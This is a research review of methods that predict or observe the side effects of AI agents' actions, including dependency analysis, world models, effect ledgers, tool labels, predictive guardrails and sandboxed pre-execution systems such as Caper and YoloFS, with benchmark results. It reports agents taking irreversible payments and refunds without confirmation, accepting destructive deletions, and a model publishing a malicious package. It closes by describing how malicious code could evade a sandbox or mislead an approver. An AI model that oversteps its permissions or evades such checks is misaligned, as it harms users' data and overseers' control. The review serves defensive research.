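In 500 trials on a test application with five kinds of fault, GuardedAct reduced the share of previously healthy services that a repair damaged from 25.6% to 5.2%. Restricting the model to five types of action, with no other check, reduced the figure to 14.2%, so more than half of the improvement didn't need the graph. GuardedAct also sent 35% of actions to people, so its result partly reflects human review.

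GuardedAct assigns a configuration rollback r = 0.9, and under its formula the rollback's RC can never fall below 0.9, however many services it would harm in the simulation. At the default threshold, every configuration rollback therefore runs without review, even though restoring an old setting can break anything that has come to depend on the new one.

### Dependencies that the map leaves out

GuardedAct assumes that its graph is complete, which is rarely safe. SPEX and ConfigX can't analyze a program without its source code. cDep can read compiled Java but doesn't follow settings into outside libraries. When a build step generates code, the analysis has to cover the generated files, which may not exist until the build has run.

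Programs can also load components while running. One person who replied to the ConfigX team used a plugin that replaced the settings before they reached the server, so the file ConfigX had checked didn't determine the server's behavior.

Remote settings cause a similar problem. *IntelliSA* (Mei and Fu, 2026) describes a checker that flagged the username `ironic` in a setup script as an exposed secret. The username was a harmless fallback, and the script normally got the value from an external store that the checker couldn't read. This was a false alarm, but an agent could just as easily miss a real dependency because the value that reveals it is on another server.

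Some dependencies exist only in people's habits, such as an accountant downloading a report every Monday. *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts* (Seedat, 2026) proposes extending the graph to dashboards, database structures and other things that ordinary code analysis leaves out, and using similar wording to suggest where to start looking. That could connect a renamed measurement to the dashboard that displays it. The proposal has not yet been shown to reduce harm, and it would miss the accountant's routine unless someone had written it down.

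Adding more links to the map also produces more warnings. GLITCH, the checker in Mei and Fu's example, found 94% of the known security problems in a set of setup scripts, but only 42% of its warnings were correct. Claude-4 raised fewer false alarms but found only 62% of the problems. Mei and Fu got better results, with an F1 score of 83%, by using GLITCH to search broadly and a small trained model to filter its warnings.

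An agent can avoid much of the noise by running the checker with and without its proposed edit, and looking first at the warnings that appear only with the edit. In the shop example, this would filter out old warnings about unrelated settings and leave the one about the two timeouts.

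## Predicting effects with a model of the environment

A dependency map shows which parts of a system a change could affect. To decide whether to make the change, an agent also has to predict the system's next state. Researchers call a model that does this a world model. It can be a network trained for the purpose or an ordinary language model prompted to predict the outcome.

To predict an action's effects, the agent must know the relevant parts of the current state and the rules that govern the system, then apply those rules in the right order. A model can learn patterns from past transitions, which are records of a system's state before and after an action, or the agent can read the live system's rules just before it acts.

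A model trained on thousands of past builds would predict that `make clean` deletes `build/`, because it usually does. That prediction would be wrong in the workspace where the Makefile deletes the source code. An agent that read the Makefile could predict the effect correctly in both workspaces, but this case is easy because the rule is short and the agent can open the file that contains it. Effects are harder to predict in business software, which has long chains of rules.

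### Hidden workflows in ServiceNow

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a developer version of ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment, support requests and staff accounts. This version contains more than 4,000 business rules, which are scripts that run when a record changes, and 55 workflows, which carry out longer processes. Agents act through 108 tools, such as one that assigns a laptop to an employee.

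Two of the workflows can combine to take assets away from a user when an agent assigns a new one. The first lowers a user's clearance by one level when an assignment leaves them with more than three assets. The second runs when a user's clearance changes, and removes any asset that requires a higher level than the user has. Suppose an agent gives a user a fourth laptop. The assignment is valid, but it lowers the user's clearance, and the user may then lose equipment that the agent never mentioned. The tool returns only a confirmation that the assignment succeeded.

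The researchers wrote 50 tasks around traps of this kind, using ten templates with five variants each. Each task takes about 13 actions and has a constraint, such as that nobody may receive an asset above their clearance. Agents saw only the tools' replies in one condition, and in the other they also received the platform's audit log, which lists the fields each action changed, with the old and new values. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed and the percentage completed without breaking a constraint.

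| Model | Replies only: completed | Replies only: no violation | With log: completed | With log: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22 | 2 | 32 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38 | 6 | 42 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 4 | 58 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 | 8 | 36 | 14 |

With 50 tasks, 2% is a single task, so the differences between models mean little. But the log helped all four. Without it, Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 tasks and broke a constraint in 14 of them. As in SABER, every task contains a trap, so these rates don't apply to everyday work.

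The log shows an effect only after it has happened. Before assigning the next asset, an agent can use the log to notice that a user's clearance has dropped, but not to prevent the drop. Logs are also long and expensive to process. One update to a support request produced 88 entries across four tables, and access to the log raised Sonnet 4.5's cost from $1.79 to $3.60 per task. Even with the log, the models lost track of records that changed several times. Some tasks were impossible to complete within the constraints, and none of the models recognized this, although the prompt included an instruction to report such cases.

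### Scoring a prediction

Gupta and colleagues also asked models to predict the log entries. They scored each prediction by its overlap with the real log, a measure known as intersection over union:

overlap = |P ∩ A| / |P ∪ A|

P is the set of predicted changes and A is the set of actual changes. The numerator is the number of changes in both sets, and the denominator is the number in at least one. A prediction counts as a match only if its table, field, old value and new value are all correct.

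Suppose an agent assigns a laptop to Alice, who already has three assets:

| Change | Happened | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop's owner: nobody → Alice | Yes | Yes |
| Alice's clearance: 3 → 2 | Yes | No |
| Phone's owner: Alice → nobody | Yes | No |
| Laptop's location: warehouse → office | No | Yes |

One change appears in both sets and four appear in at least one, so the overlap is 1/4, or 25%. A model can't raise its score by predicting every possible change, because wrong guesses increase the denominator. But the measure weights every change equally. The agent missed the two changes that Alice would care about, and it would have scored the same if it had missed two trivial ones.

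GPT-5.1 averaged 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22%. The models usually predicted too few changes or missed the less obvious ones. For example, creating a support request also updates a table of performance measurements.

### Trained models and discovery agents

Nair and colleagues built CascadeBench, a benchmark that compares the two sources of knowledge more directly. They invented the database tables, so no model could have memorized them. In each case, one action sets off between three and seven rules. ServiceNow runs the rules to produce the correct answer, but the model has to predict the changes without running anything.

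Each model was tested without the rules, with all the relevant rules in the prompt, and as a "discovery agent", which starts without the rules but can query the live system up to 15 times before it answers. For example, it can read the rules attached to a table or the current values in a record. The scores are overlaps in percent.

| Model | No rules | Agent finds the rules | Rules supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
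| GPT-5 | 9.8 | 32.1 | 41.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9 | 32.0 | 40.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.3 | 29.7 | 38.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.4 | 31.2 | 41.4 |

The agents gained about 70% as much from looking up the rules as they would have from being given them. But no model in the table scored above 42% even when given every relevant rule, so finding the rules is only part of the problem.

In one of two failures examined by hand, an agent marked a contract obligation as overdue, which set off five rules and changed 48 fields. The model predicted 26 changes, of which 14 were correct, giving an overlap of 14/60, or 23%. It predicted the effects of the first two rules well but missed nearly all the effects of the later ones. In both cases, the model also left out fields of newly created records and predicted that a rule would change one record when it looped through several. Missing the effects furthest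 down the chain is bad for safety because users are least likely to expect them.

To test whether training helps, the team trained three open models on recorded transitions from made-up companies. After training, Gemma-4-31B scored 91.6% on systems like those in its training data. On CascadeBench, with the rules in the prompt, it scored about 41%, up from 38% before training. Training helped Qwen-3.5-27B more, raising its CascadeBench score with the rules from 40% to 51%. That was the best result of any model, so training may have taught it something general about following rules. Without the rules, none of the trained models scored above 12.2%.

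CascadeBench is a hard test for the trained models because the researchers designed it so that memory would not help. On World of Workflows, which uses ServiceNow's standard tables, the same training raised the three models' scores by about 10 points when the prompt contained no rules. A company that rarely changes its rules could probably do even better by training on its own history.

The trained Gemma model scored 12.5% as a discovery agent, hardly better than without any lookup, because models of that size don't search reliably. The stronger models in the table date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may be better at searching and at following long chains. They still can't know an invented company's rules without reading them, so they should still do much better with the rules than without them.

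### Effects that the rules don't determine

Nair and colleagues sort effects into three tiers by what an agent needs to know to predict them. An agent can predict Tier 1 effects from the definitions of the database fields alone. For instance, a new user account starts active because that is the field's default. Tier 2 effects require following a chain of rules. For example, giving a support request top priority might also create an escalation record.

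Tier 3 effects also depend on how the platform runs the rules. If two rules write different values to the same field and one runs in the background, the final value depends on which rule finishes last. An agent that reads both rules can see that they conflict, but it can't tell from the settings which value will remain, because that depends on the platform's internal scheduling.

The researchers scored the tiers separately on 37 cases. For Tiers 1 and 2 they used a looser measure that ignores the new values, so these results aren't comparable with those in the table. Without the rules, the four models in the table scored 56% to 58% on Tier 1 but no more than 4% on Tier 2. As discovery agents, they reached 62% to 65% on Tier 2, close to their scores with the rules supplied. On Tier 3, where the value had to be right, they scored 47% to 55% when they looked up the rules and 56% to 60% when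 they had them from the start. The Tier 3 cases included only conflicts that show up in the audit log, not other timing effects that may be even harder to predict.

When a build runs several jobs at once and two targets write to the same file, the result can differ from run to run. An agent can find the conflict by reading the Makefile, but from reading alone it can only list the possible outcomes and say that it doesn't know which will occur. If any of them is unacceptable, the agent has enough reason not to run the command.

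### Learn the dynamics or look them up

Gupta and colleagues argue that agents should learn how a system behaves. In a real company, the agent often can't see the workflows, and audit logs may be too slow, expensive or sensitive to share. A reliable agent would therefore predict what the log will show before it acts, compare that with what happens, and correct its model. It could also try small actions to see how the system reacts.

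Nair and colleagues reply that a learned model goes out of date when an administrator edits the rules, so an agent should read the current rules. They still see a role for learning, and suggest training agents to know when and where to look things up.

The disagreement is largely about access to the rules. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that a discovery agent can do no better than a model working from its prompt if the agent's permissions keep it from reading the rules. This is another reason to let an agent read configuration that it isn't allowed to change.

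A learned prediction is also available immediately, while a lookup may take many queries, which would be wasteful before every harmless command. And an agent needs general knowledge to search well, such as the fact that ServiceNow keeps its business rules in a table called `sys_script`.

A coding agent's model can learn the basic behavior of `make`, `git` and `rm` in training, because it is much the same on most machines. A Makefile's contents are specific to the project and can change at any time, so the agent should read them. When the agent can read the configuration, doing so seems clearly better than guessing from training.

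### Keeping a record of hidden rules

An agent that can't read the rules may still be able to work them out by experiment. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harness called E-Ledger that keeps a written record of what the agent learns. Part of the record lists hidden rules, and the rest tracks the current state of the task. Before each action, ordinary program code uses the record to judge the system's state and checks the action against the company's policies.

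The list of hidden rules starts out empty. After each practice run, a language model looks for signs of an effect that no tool reported and proposes a rule to explain it. Another agent then tests the rule on new records in a separate test environment, taking up to 50 actions. The rule goes on the list only if the experiment supports it.

In one practice task, an agent registered a server at a cost of $10,500, but the system stored $12,575. The first hypothesis was that the platform raises any cost above $10,000. The testing agent entered $9,000 and $10,000, and the system stored $10,850 and $12,000, so there was no such threshold. All three results fit a simple formula:

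stored cost = 1.15 × entered cost + $500

One of the benchmark's policies restricts transfers of assets worth more than $10,000. An item that the agent entered at $9,000 now falls under that policy.

Gao and colleagues tested newer models on World of Workflows. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model completed without breaking a policy.

| Model | Plain agent | E-Ledger before practice | E-Ledger after practice |
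|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35 | 35 | 65 |
| Kimi K3 | 20 | 25 | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 35 | 30 | 75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25 | 50 | 80 |

The plain agents did better than the older models, which scored 2% to 8% when they saw only tool replies. The results aren't directly comparable, because the newer test used only 20 of the 50 tasks and a different setup.

Practice improved both the record and the agents' instructions, but most of the gain seems to come from the hidden rules. Removing the rules from the finished GLM version lowered its score from 75% to 40%. Policy checks alone helped less. They stopped every violation by GPT-5.6 Terra, but the model completed fewer tasks, so its safe completion rate stayed at 35%.

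The record was also quite accurate. Across the four models, 49 of the 54 rules were fully correct, and the other five had the right mechanism but were wrong about when it applied. Testing the proposals appears to help, since writing them into GLM's record untested lowered its score from 75% to 65%, although the difference is only two tasks.

The practice and test tasks were variants of the same ten types, so these results show that a record helps with similar work in the same system, but not that it would help at another company. During practice, the method also relied on feedback from the benchmark's evaluator and on access to the system's internal state. A written record can go out of date just as a trained model can, but a person can read it and correct a single line.

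### Tools that declare their effects

Toolmakers could save agents some of this work by stating what each tool does. For *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office in which every tool has a label showing whether it only calculates, reads data, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible, such as sending an email. Each tool also declares which records it reads and writes, and whether repeating a call has a further effect. With these declarations, a simple program can check whether an agent asked before taking an irreversible action and whether it read a record before changing it.

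The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on examples of correct behavior. Its success rate on office tasks rose from 53% to 99%. In an online shop that it had not seen in training, its success rate rose from 74% to 83%, but it also became less cautious. Over 547 tasks, it made 24 payments, cancellations and refunds without the user's confirmation, up from 7 before training.

The model had seen the tools' names and descriptions during training, but not the labels. It had probably learned to ask before using particular office tools, rather than before irreversible actions in general. Kovalenko and Redchych then added the labels to the descriptions and varied the tools' names, but this only reduced the unconfirmed actions to 19. They trained another version to decline when the available tools didn't fit the request. It made 64 unconfirmed actions in the shop, so training that improves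 one kind of restraint can weaken another.

A harness could block any call labeled irreversible until the user confirms it, which would be more reliable than depending on a small model to ask. But a label normally covers only what the tool itself does. In ServiceNow, assigning a laptop would count as an ordinary, correctable change, regardless of which workflows it triggers. The shell tool would need a separate label for each command, and even a label for `make clean` would be inadequate because the command's effects depend on the Makefile.

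### From a prediction to a safer decision

A correct prediction prevents harm only if the agent or the harness acts on it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated household tasks and in simulated office work with limits on the tools, files and information that agents may use. A language model predicted whether a proposed action would break a safety rule immediately or lead to a violation later. In most tests, the same model was both the agent and the predictor.

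The agents worked without predictions, with a predictor they could consult, or with a required check that could block an action and make the agent revise it. The table gives the results for office work on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Safety: no prediction | Safety: optional | Safety: required | Completion: no prediction | Completion: required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
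| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The required check made all four models safer at office work. In the household, the share of tasks that agents completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini 3.7 Flash but fell for the other three models. With the check, agents used about six times as many tokens in the office and three times as many in the household.

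Predictions had little effect when agents could choose whether to request them. Agents consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of office tasks and in no more than 16% of household tasks. In office tasks, they usually changed their next action after consulting it, but rarely from an unsafe action to a safe one.

The researchers also tested the predictions themselves, using recorded runs and seven models. Many predictors were accurate overall but missed a large share of the risky actions. This can happen because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time. Several models missed more of the risks when they had to look beyond the next action. However, looking five actions ahead also requires guessing what the agent will do, so the models didn't necessarily misunderstand the environment.

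Zhao and colleagues altered the predictions to test whether agents use their content. When they replaced the explanation with irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose by 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. They conclude that safety gains don't depend on agents making good use of the content. The experiment supports this less strongly than it appears to, because four of the five alterations kept the verdict of "risky" or "not risky". The check could therefore still block the same kinds of action even when the explanation was useless. When the researchers also reversed the verdict, the safety score rose to 90.1 but completion fell to 13.7, so an agent can score well on safety while getting very little done.

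The session logs give clearer evidence that agents misuse predictions. In one office task, the predictor reported no risk, and the agent took this as confirmation that it could publish a document and did not check further. A false report of no risk can be worse than no prediction if it stops an agent from opening a file it would otherwise have read.

In a final test, the researchers replaced the prediction with the observed result of running the action in a separate copy. Qwen scored 84.7 for safety and 78.3 for completion, slightly below its scores with predictions. This may be partly because each check covered only one action and could not prevent violations later in the task. Both the predictor and the agent could see the written policies, and the study did not focus on effects hidden in configuration, so the results show more about how agents respond to warnings than about whether a prediction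 or a trial run would reveal what `make clean` would delete.

A predictor would be more useful to a coding agent if it listed the changes it expects as well as a risk verdict. The agent can't easily check a verdict of "no risk", but it can check a prediction that the command will delete only `build/`, by reading the Makefile or running the command in a copy of the project.

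## Running the command in a copy and observing its effects

Running a command can show effects that are unclear from reading its code. A program must go through the operating system to open any file or make any connection, so a recording of these requests shows much of what it did, even when the code is hard to understand. Before anyone built such checks for coding agents, researchers traced running programs to explain past failures.

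### Tracing a failure back to a setting

*Automating configuration troubleshooting with dynamic information flow analysis* (Attariyan and Flinn, 2010) introduced ConfAid, a tool for people whose program crashes or gives wrong output because of a setting they can't identify. The user reproduces the failure while ConfAid tracks how information from the configuration file flows through the running program. ConfAid works on compiled programs, so it doesn't need the source code that SPEX requires.

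Attariyan and Flinn (2011) illustrate the method with a program that fails when its configuration file contains the option `ExecCGI`. When the program reads the option, ConfAid marks the memory that holds it. The program uses this value to set a variable called `execute_cgi`, so ConfAid marks the variable too. Later, the program tests `execute_cgi` and takes the branch that leads to the error. ConfAid determines that the other branch would have avoided the error and reports `ExecCGI` as the likely cause.

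If T_x is the set of settings that could change the variable x, then the instruction x = y + z gives

T_x = T_y ∪ T_z

A setting can also influence x by determining which branch runs. To find such influences, ConfAid makes the program run the branch it didn't take, for up to 80 instructions by default, and then undoes its effects. An early version traced failures to almost every setting in the file. The finished tool therefore gives influence through a branch half the weight of influence through a calculation, and ranks the settings by weight.

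The researchers introduced 18 real misconfigurations into OpenSSH (a program for logging in to remote machines), Apache and the mail server Postfix. ConfAid ranked the true cause first in 13 cases and second in the other five, taking a minute and a half on average. It also ranked the cause first or second for 55 of 60 randomly generated errors. In three of the five remaining cases, the error was a setting missing from the file, so ConfAid had nothing to mark.

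ConfAid needs a failure that someone has noticed and can reproduce. It can therefore help repair a server that won't start, but it can't help an agent that has just deleted the source code.

### From diagnosis to inspection beforehand

An earlier paper from the same research group, *AutoBash* (Su, Attariyan and Flinn, 2007), describes a modified version of Linux that tries a possible repair before committing to it. The system can undo everything the repair does, and it holds back anything that would appear on the screen or go out over the network. It then runs a set of tests, keeps the repair if they all pass, and otherwise undoes it and tries the next one.

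These tests cover only what someone thought to check, so a repair that also deleted an untested file would pass. A more recent Linux tool, `try`, introduced by Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, shows the changes themselves. According to *ShellVis* (2026), `try` runs a command in a partial sandbox that simulates writing to files, so the user can inspect the changes before applying them. *ShellVis* extends this to scripts by showing what each command does. *NaSh* (2025) proposed a similar approach for commands that a language model writes, keeping each command's file changes in a separate layer so that they can be undone much later.

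Someone still has to read the list of changes and decide whether to accept them. Asking the user each time would bring back approval fatigue when an agent issues hundreds of commands. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, uses a second language model for this review.

### How Caper checks a command

Running a command in isolation before deciding whether to keep its effects is called pre-execution. Caper does this for every shell command in five steps:

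1. It saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network off and a time limit, while a Linux tool called `strace` records the program's requests to the operating system. The agent doesn't receive the output yet.
3. It condenses the recording into a short effects report.
4. A language model acting as approver compares the report with the user's task, the conversation so far and the command, and decides whether to allow or block the command.
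5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changed container and gives the agent the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent the reason, with an instruction to find a safer method rather than retry the same operation in another form.

An allowed command runs only once, so the project keeps the changes the approver assessed. If the command ran once as a trial and again for real, the second run might make different changes.

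Most of what `strace` records is routine, such as loading standard libraries. The report keeps lasting changes to files, attempted connections, output, and reads of passwords or keys. For small text files, it shows the changed lines. For a connection attempt, it lists the files that the same process had already read, since the process might have been trying to send their contents. The median report is 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw recording.

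In one SABER task, the agent runs `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, which sounds like it checks the project's dependencies. The report showed that the script had read the `.env` file and then tried to contact outside addresses, but the attempts failed because the network was off. The approver blocked the command.

Caper also blocked `make migrate`, the command that auto mode had allowed. The database file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver concluded that data had been lost. The agent then read the migration script, backed up the database and ran the script directly, which left the tables intact. Detecting the loss from the file size was somewhat lucky, because the harmful target also ran `VACUUM`, which compacts a database. Without `VACUUM`, a single-file database often stays the same size after someone deletes a table.

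### Safe twins

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, to measure false blocks as well as harm. It is based on 13 small projects from Zhong and colleagues' tests of YoloFS. In each task, the user asks the agent to do an ordinary job, such as deploying the project, by running a particular tool.

In the 102 dangerous tasks, the tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file it should have left alone. The harmful code may be in a readable script, in a script that a Makefile calls, at the end of a longer chain of scripts, or in a compiled program whose source is missing. One deployment tool, for example, replaces the contents of `src/app.js` with the comment `// removed`.

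Each dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request, command and files, except that the tool's code is harmless. Blocking the tool in a safe twin is therefore always a false block.

### Results on the two benchmarks

The researchers compared Caper with CARE, Claude Code's auto mode, YoloFS and three guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe text or actions. All used the same agent model, GLM-5.3-Flash. The table gives percentages of tasks, 682 of which are from SABER.

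| System | SABER: harmed | SABER: safely completed | YoloFS-Ext: harmed | YoloFS-Ext: safely completed | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7 | 57.4 | 71.6 | 17.6 | – |
| CARE | 15.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 15.7 | 2.0 |
| TS-Guard | 18.8 | 44.7 | 94.1 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6 | 53.1 | 62.7 | 18.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0 | 52.1 | 67.6 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| YoloFS | 21.2 | 54.1 | 35.3 | 22.5 | – |
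| Auto mode | 14.8 | 44.0 | 62.7 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0 | 45.5 | 6.9 | 40.2 | 2.0 |
| Caper | 6.7 | 48.6 | 7.8 | 60.8 | 1.0 |

With Caper, 6.7% of SABER tasks ended with harm, compared with at least 14.8% for the other systems. On YoloFS-Ext, the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. The comparison within Claude Code is especially informative because auto mode and Caper used the same agent and approver model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper cut the share of YoloFS-Ext tasks with harm from 62.7% to 6.9%.

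The SABER rates aren't comparable with those Hu and colleagues reported, because the earlier rates leave out some harmless runs. Wu and colleagues also corrected scoring errors, such as counting a script as run when the agent had only written it to a file. Caper still did best under the original scoring, with a rate of 9.0% against at least 16.0% for the others.

Caper made agents safer on SABER, but they also got less done. They safely completed 48.6% of the tasks with Caper and 57.4% with no approval, and with Caper they declined or stopped to ask the user about twice as often. Caper blocked almost a quarter of all commands on SABER. Many of those blocks were probably correct, since every SABER task contains a hazard, but the drop in completed tasks suggests that some were not.

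Caper's median decision took 3.2 seconds, which adds roughly half a minute to a task with about ten decisions. Taking the snapshot and comparing files adds another half second for each allowed command. The agent and approver together cost $0.019 per SABER task, three times as much as the agent alone. The approver accounts for nearly all of the increase, and it cost almost as much without an effects report. The test projects were small, and scanning a large one before and after each command would take longer.

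### Predicted and observed effects

Wu and colleagues also directly compared observing a command's effects with predicting them. Before the command ran, GPT-5.6 Luna read it, followed its references to other files up to three levels deep, and predicted the effects. The approver then received this prediction instead of the effects report. Everything else stayed the same, and the approver had the full conversation in both cases.

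| Additional evidence | Dangerous tasks harmed | Dangerous tasks safely completed | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Predicted effects | 3.9% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| Observed effects | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects, without changed lines | 13.7% | 61.8% | 2.9% |

Prediction and observation both reduced harm. Harm occurred in four tasks (3.9%) with predictions and eight (7.8%) with observed effects, a difference too small to show that prediction is safer. The difference in false blocks was far larger. The approver wrongly blocked 63 of the 102 twins when given predictions and only one when given observed effects.

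This is partly because a model can't easily read a compiled program. With predictions, the approver blocked all 24 twins involving a compiled program, but it also blocked 39 of the other 78, whose code the predicting model could read. Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction leaves the approver uncertain, so it blocks the command to be safe. An observed run removes much of that uncertainty by showing that no protected file changed.

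Without the changed lines, the number of harmful overwrites rose from 3 to 10, while the number of harmful deletions hardly changed. A missing file is suspicious on its own, but a change in file size may only reflect a normal edit.

Harm fell to 1.0%, with no false blocks, when the approver received only the command and its observed effects, without the user's request or the conversation. The conversation may have made harmful effects seem justified. But this benchmark favors an approver that ignores the request, because no user in it wants the protected file destroyed, and in real work a user may want that.

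### False blocks among 1,000 commands

The cost of false blocks depends on how many commands are harmful. If N is the number of commands, p is the harmful share and f is the false-block rate, then

false blocks = N · (1 − p) · f

Suppose an agent runs 1,000 commands, of which 10 are harmful. An approver given predicted effects would block about 612 of the 990 harmless commands (61.8%), while one given observed effects would block about 10 (0.98%).

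If we treat the share of tasks harmed as the share of harmful commands missed, the approver would miss an average of 0.4 harmful commands with predictions and 0.8 with observations. Even if this small advantage is real, prediction would add about 1,500 false blocks for each additional harm it prevents. About half of the blocks based on observation would be correct, compared with fewer than 2% of those based on prediction.

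These numbers don't apply directly to everyday work. The twins all involve running an unfamiliar tool, which makes a cautious approver suspicious. Most real commands, such as `ls` or `git status`, are more transparent, so an approver with predictions would probably block far fewer than 612.

Observation, on the other hand, may produce more than 10 false blocks. The twins' tools leave every protected file intact, so the reports of their effects contain little to worry about. Real harmless commands can delete outdated code, rewrite hundreds of files or change security settings because the user asked for it, and the approver then has to judge whether each change was wanted. The estimate of 1.0% also rests on a single false block among 102 twins. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.2% to 5.3%, or about 2 to 52 false blocks in this example. Even that range may be too narrow, because the twins are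 variations on only 13 projects.

### Staging changes with YoloFS

YoloFS is the file system that Zhong and colleagues built for agents. Programs that the agent runs can read and write as usual, but YoloFS stores their changes apart from the original files. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them or discards them all. YoloFS has no separate approver, and the agent can't commit its own changes.

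YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent a summary of the changes. An agent that notices something wrong can return to an earlier snapshot without losing the rest of its work. YoloFS keeps the abandoned versions, so the agent can go back to them if reverting was a mistake.

Undoing changes can't protect secrets, so YoloFS controls access separately. If a program tries to open a file that no rule covers, YoloFS pauses the program and prompts the user, who can answer just for that attempt or create a rule for future ones. If an agent built a project with a malicious dependency that tried to read the user's login key, the prompt would be about the key rather than about a harmless-looking build command.

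Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks. In the remaining task, it decompiled the program, found the problem and asked the user. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight of the 11 tasks. For example, when a tool that was supposed to check code style deleted two files, the agent found this unusual and undid the deletion.

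In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage because it seemed consistent with the task. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but took it for normal deployment behavior. The script had run in a copy, so the user's real source code was still on the disk, and the user could have rejected the change at the final review.

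The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without. YoloFS reduced its average number of permission requests per task from 0.9 to 0.4. Codex also averaged 0.4 requests and succeeded every time. The request counts exclude YoloFS's final review. The test program approved every request, so the experiment measured interruptions rather than the quality of decisions.

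YoloFS adds little delay. In a test that repeatedly changed and built the Linux kernel, it was as fast as an ordinary file system, except that it took 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

### Why YoloFS did worse in Caper's test

In the test by Wu and colleagues, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with YoloFS. The outcome depended almost entirely on whether the agent used the undo function. Harm occurred in three of the 66 tasks where the agent used it and in 33 of the 36 where it did not. An agent may be too ready to accept the result of a command it has just chosen, whereas Caper's approver had no part in choosing the command.

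Wu and colleagues, who made a rival system, left much of YoloFS out of their test. They reproduced its change summaries and undo commands inside their own containers, but their version blocked nothing, and they judged the changes before any user could review them. The result therefore measures how well an agent corrects itself with YoloFS, not how well YoloFS protects the user's files. The two studies roughly agree on self-correction, since the agent in the original test, which used a different model, also failed to correct 27% of the tasks.

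On SABER, harm was slightly more common with YoloFS than with no approval (21.2% against 19.7%). Wu and colleagues blame leaked passwords, which would explain why YoloFS didn't help in some cases but not why it would make things worse. The confidence intervals overlap and the two setups used different harnesses, so the difference is weak evidence that YoloFS increases harm.

Neither study tested real users, so it is unclear how much the final review helps. A list of deleted files is more informative than the text of a command, but a user facing hundreds of changes at the end of a long session might approve them without reading them.

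### Effects on remote services

*DeltaBox* (2026) describes a fast system for saving and restoring agents' environments. It notes that a rollback can't reverse a write to a remote database without further cooperation, for example from the service that runs the database.

A command that needs a remote service fails in the container if the network is off, as it is in Caper. An operator could allow downloads from approved addresses, such as package registries, because the downloaded files stay in the container and a rollback removes them. Uploads to those addresses would have to stay blocked, since Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI, a registry that developers normally use to download Python packages.

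*Planarian* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) offers a partial solution for remote changes. The system passes supported requests through a program that records how to reverse each one. Before a database update, for instance, it saves the original values so it can restore them. This added only 1% to 3% to the time administration tasks took. But a reversing action can't unsend an email, and it may not undo everything a service did in response to the original request. In the ServiceNow example, taking back the fourth laptop wouldn't necessarily restore the user's clearance or return the phone.

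### Fallible judgment and one observed run

An approver can make the wrong decision even with a complete report of a command's effects. When Wu and colleagues showed the observed effects to a weaker approver model, its false blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of dangerous tasks that resulted in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Better evidence made the model more willing to allow commands but no better at recognizing harm. An operator considering a cheaper approver should test it on dangerous commands as well as harmless ones.

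*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies fixed rules to the observed effects instead of relying on a model's judgment. It raised false alarms in 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs on two benchmarks. Fixed rules work well for checking things like whether data from a secret file is about to leave the machine, but they can't determine whether the user wanted a particular file deleted.

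The container may also differ from the environment where the code will run. A script might run harmlessly on a small test database but delete records from the production one. The copy may also leave out linked folders. In the Windows junction case, comparing files before and after the run would have revealed more than 48,000 deletions in the working project, but only if the copy had included that project as well as the mirror.

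Malicious code can detect that it is running in a sandbox and behave harmlessly until it runs outside it. An attacker could also spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless, or plant text in a file, hoping the report will include it for the approver. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper in these ways.

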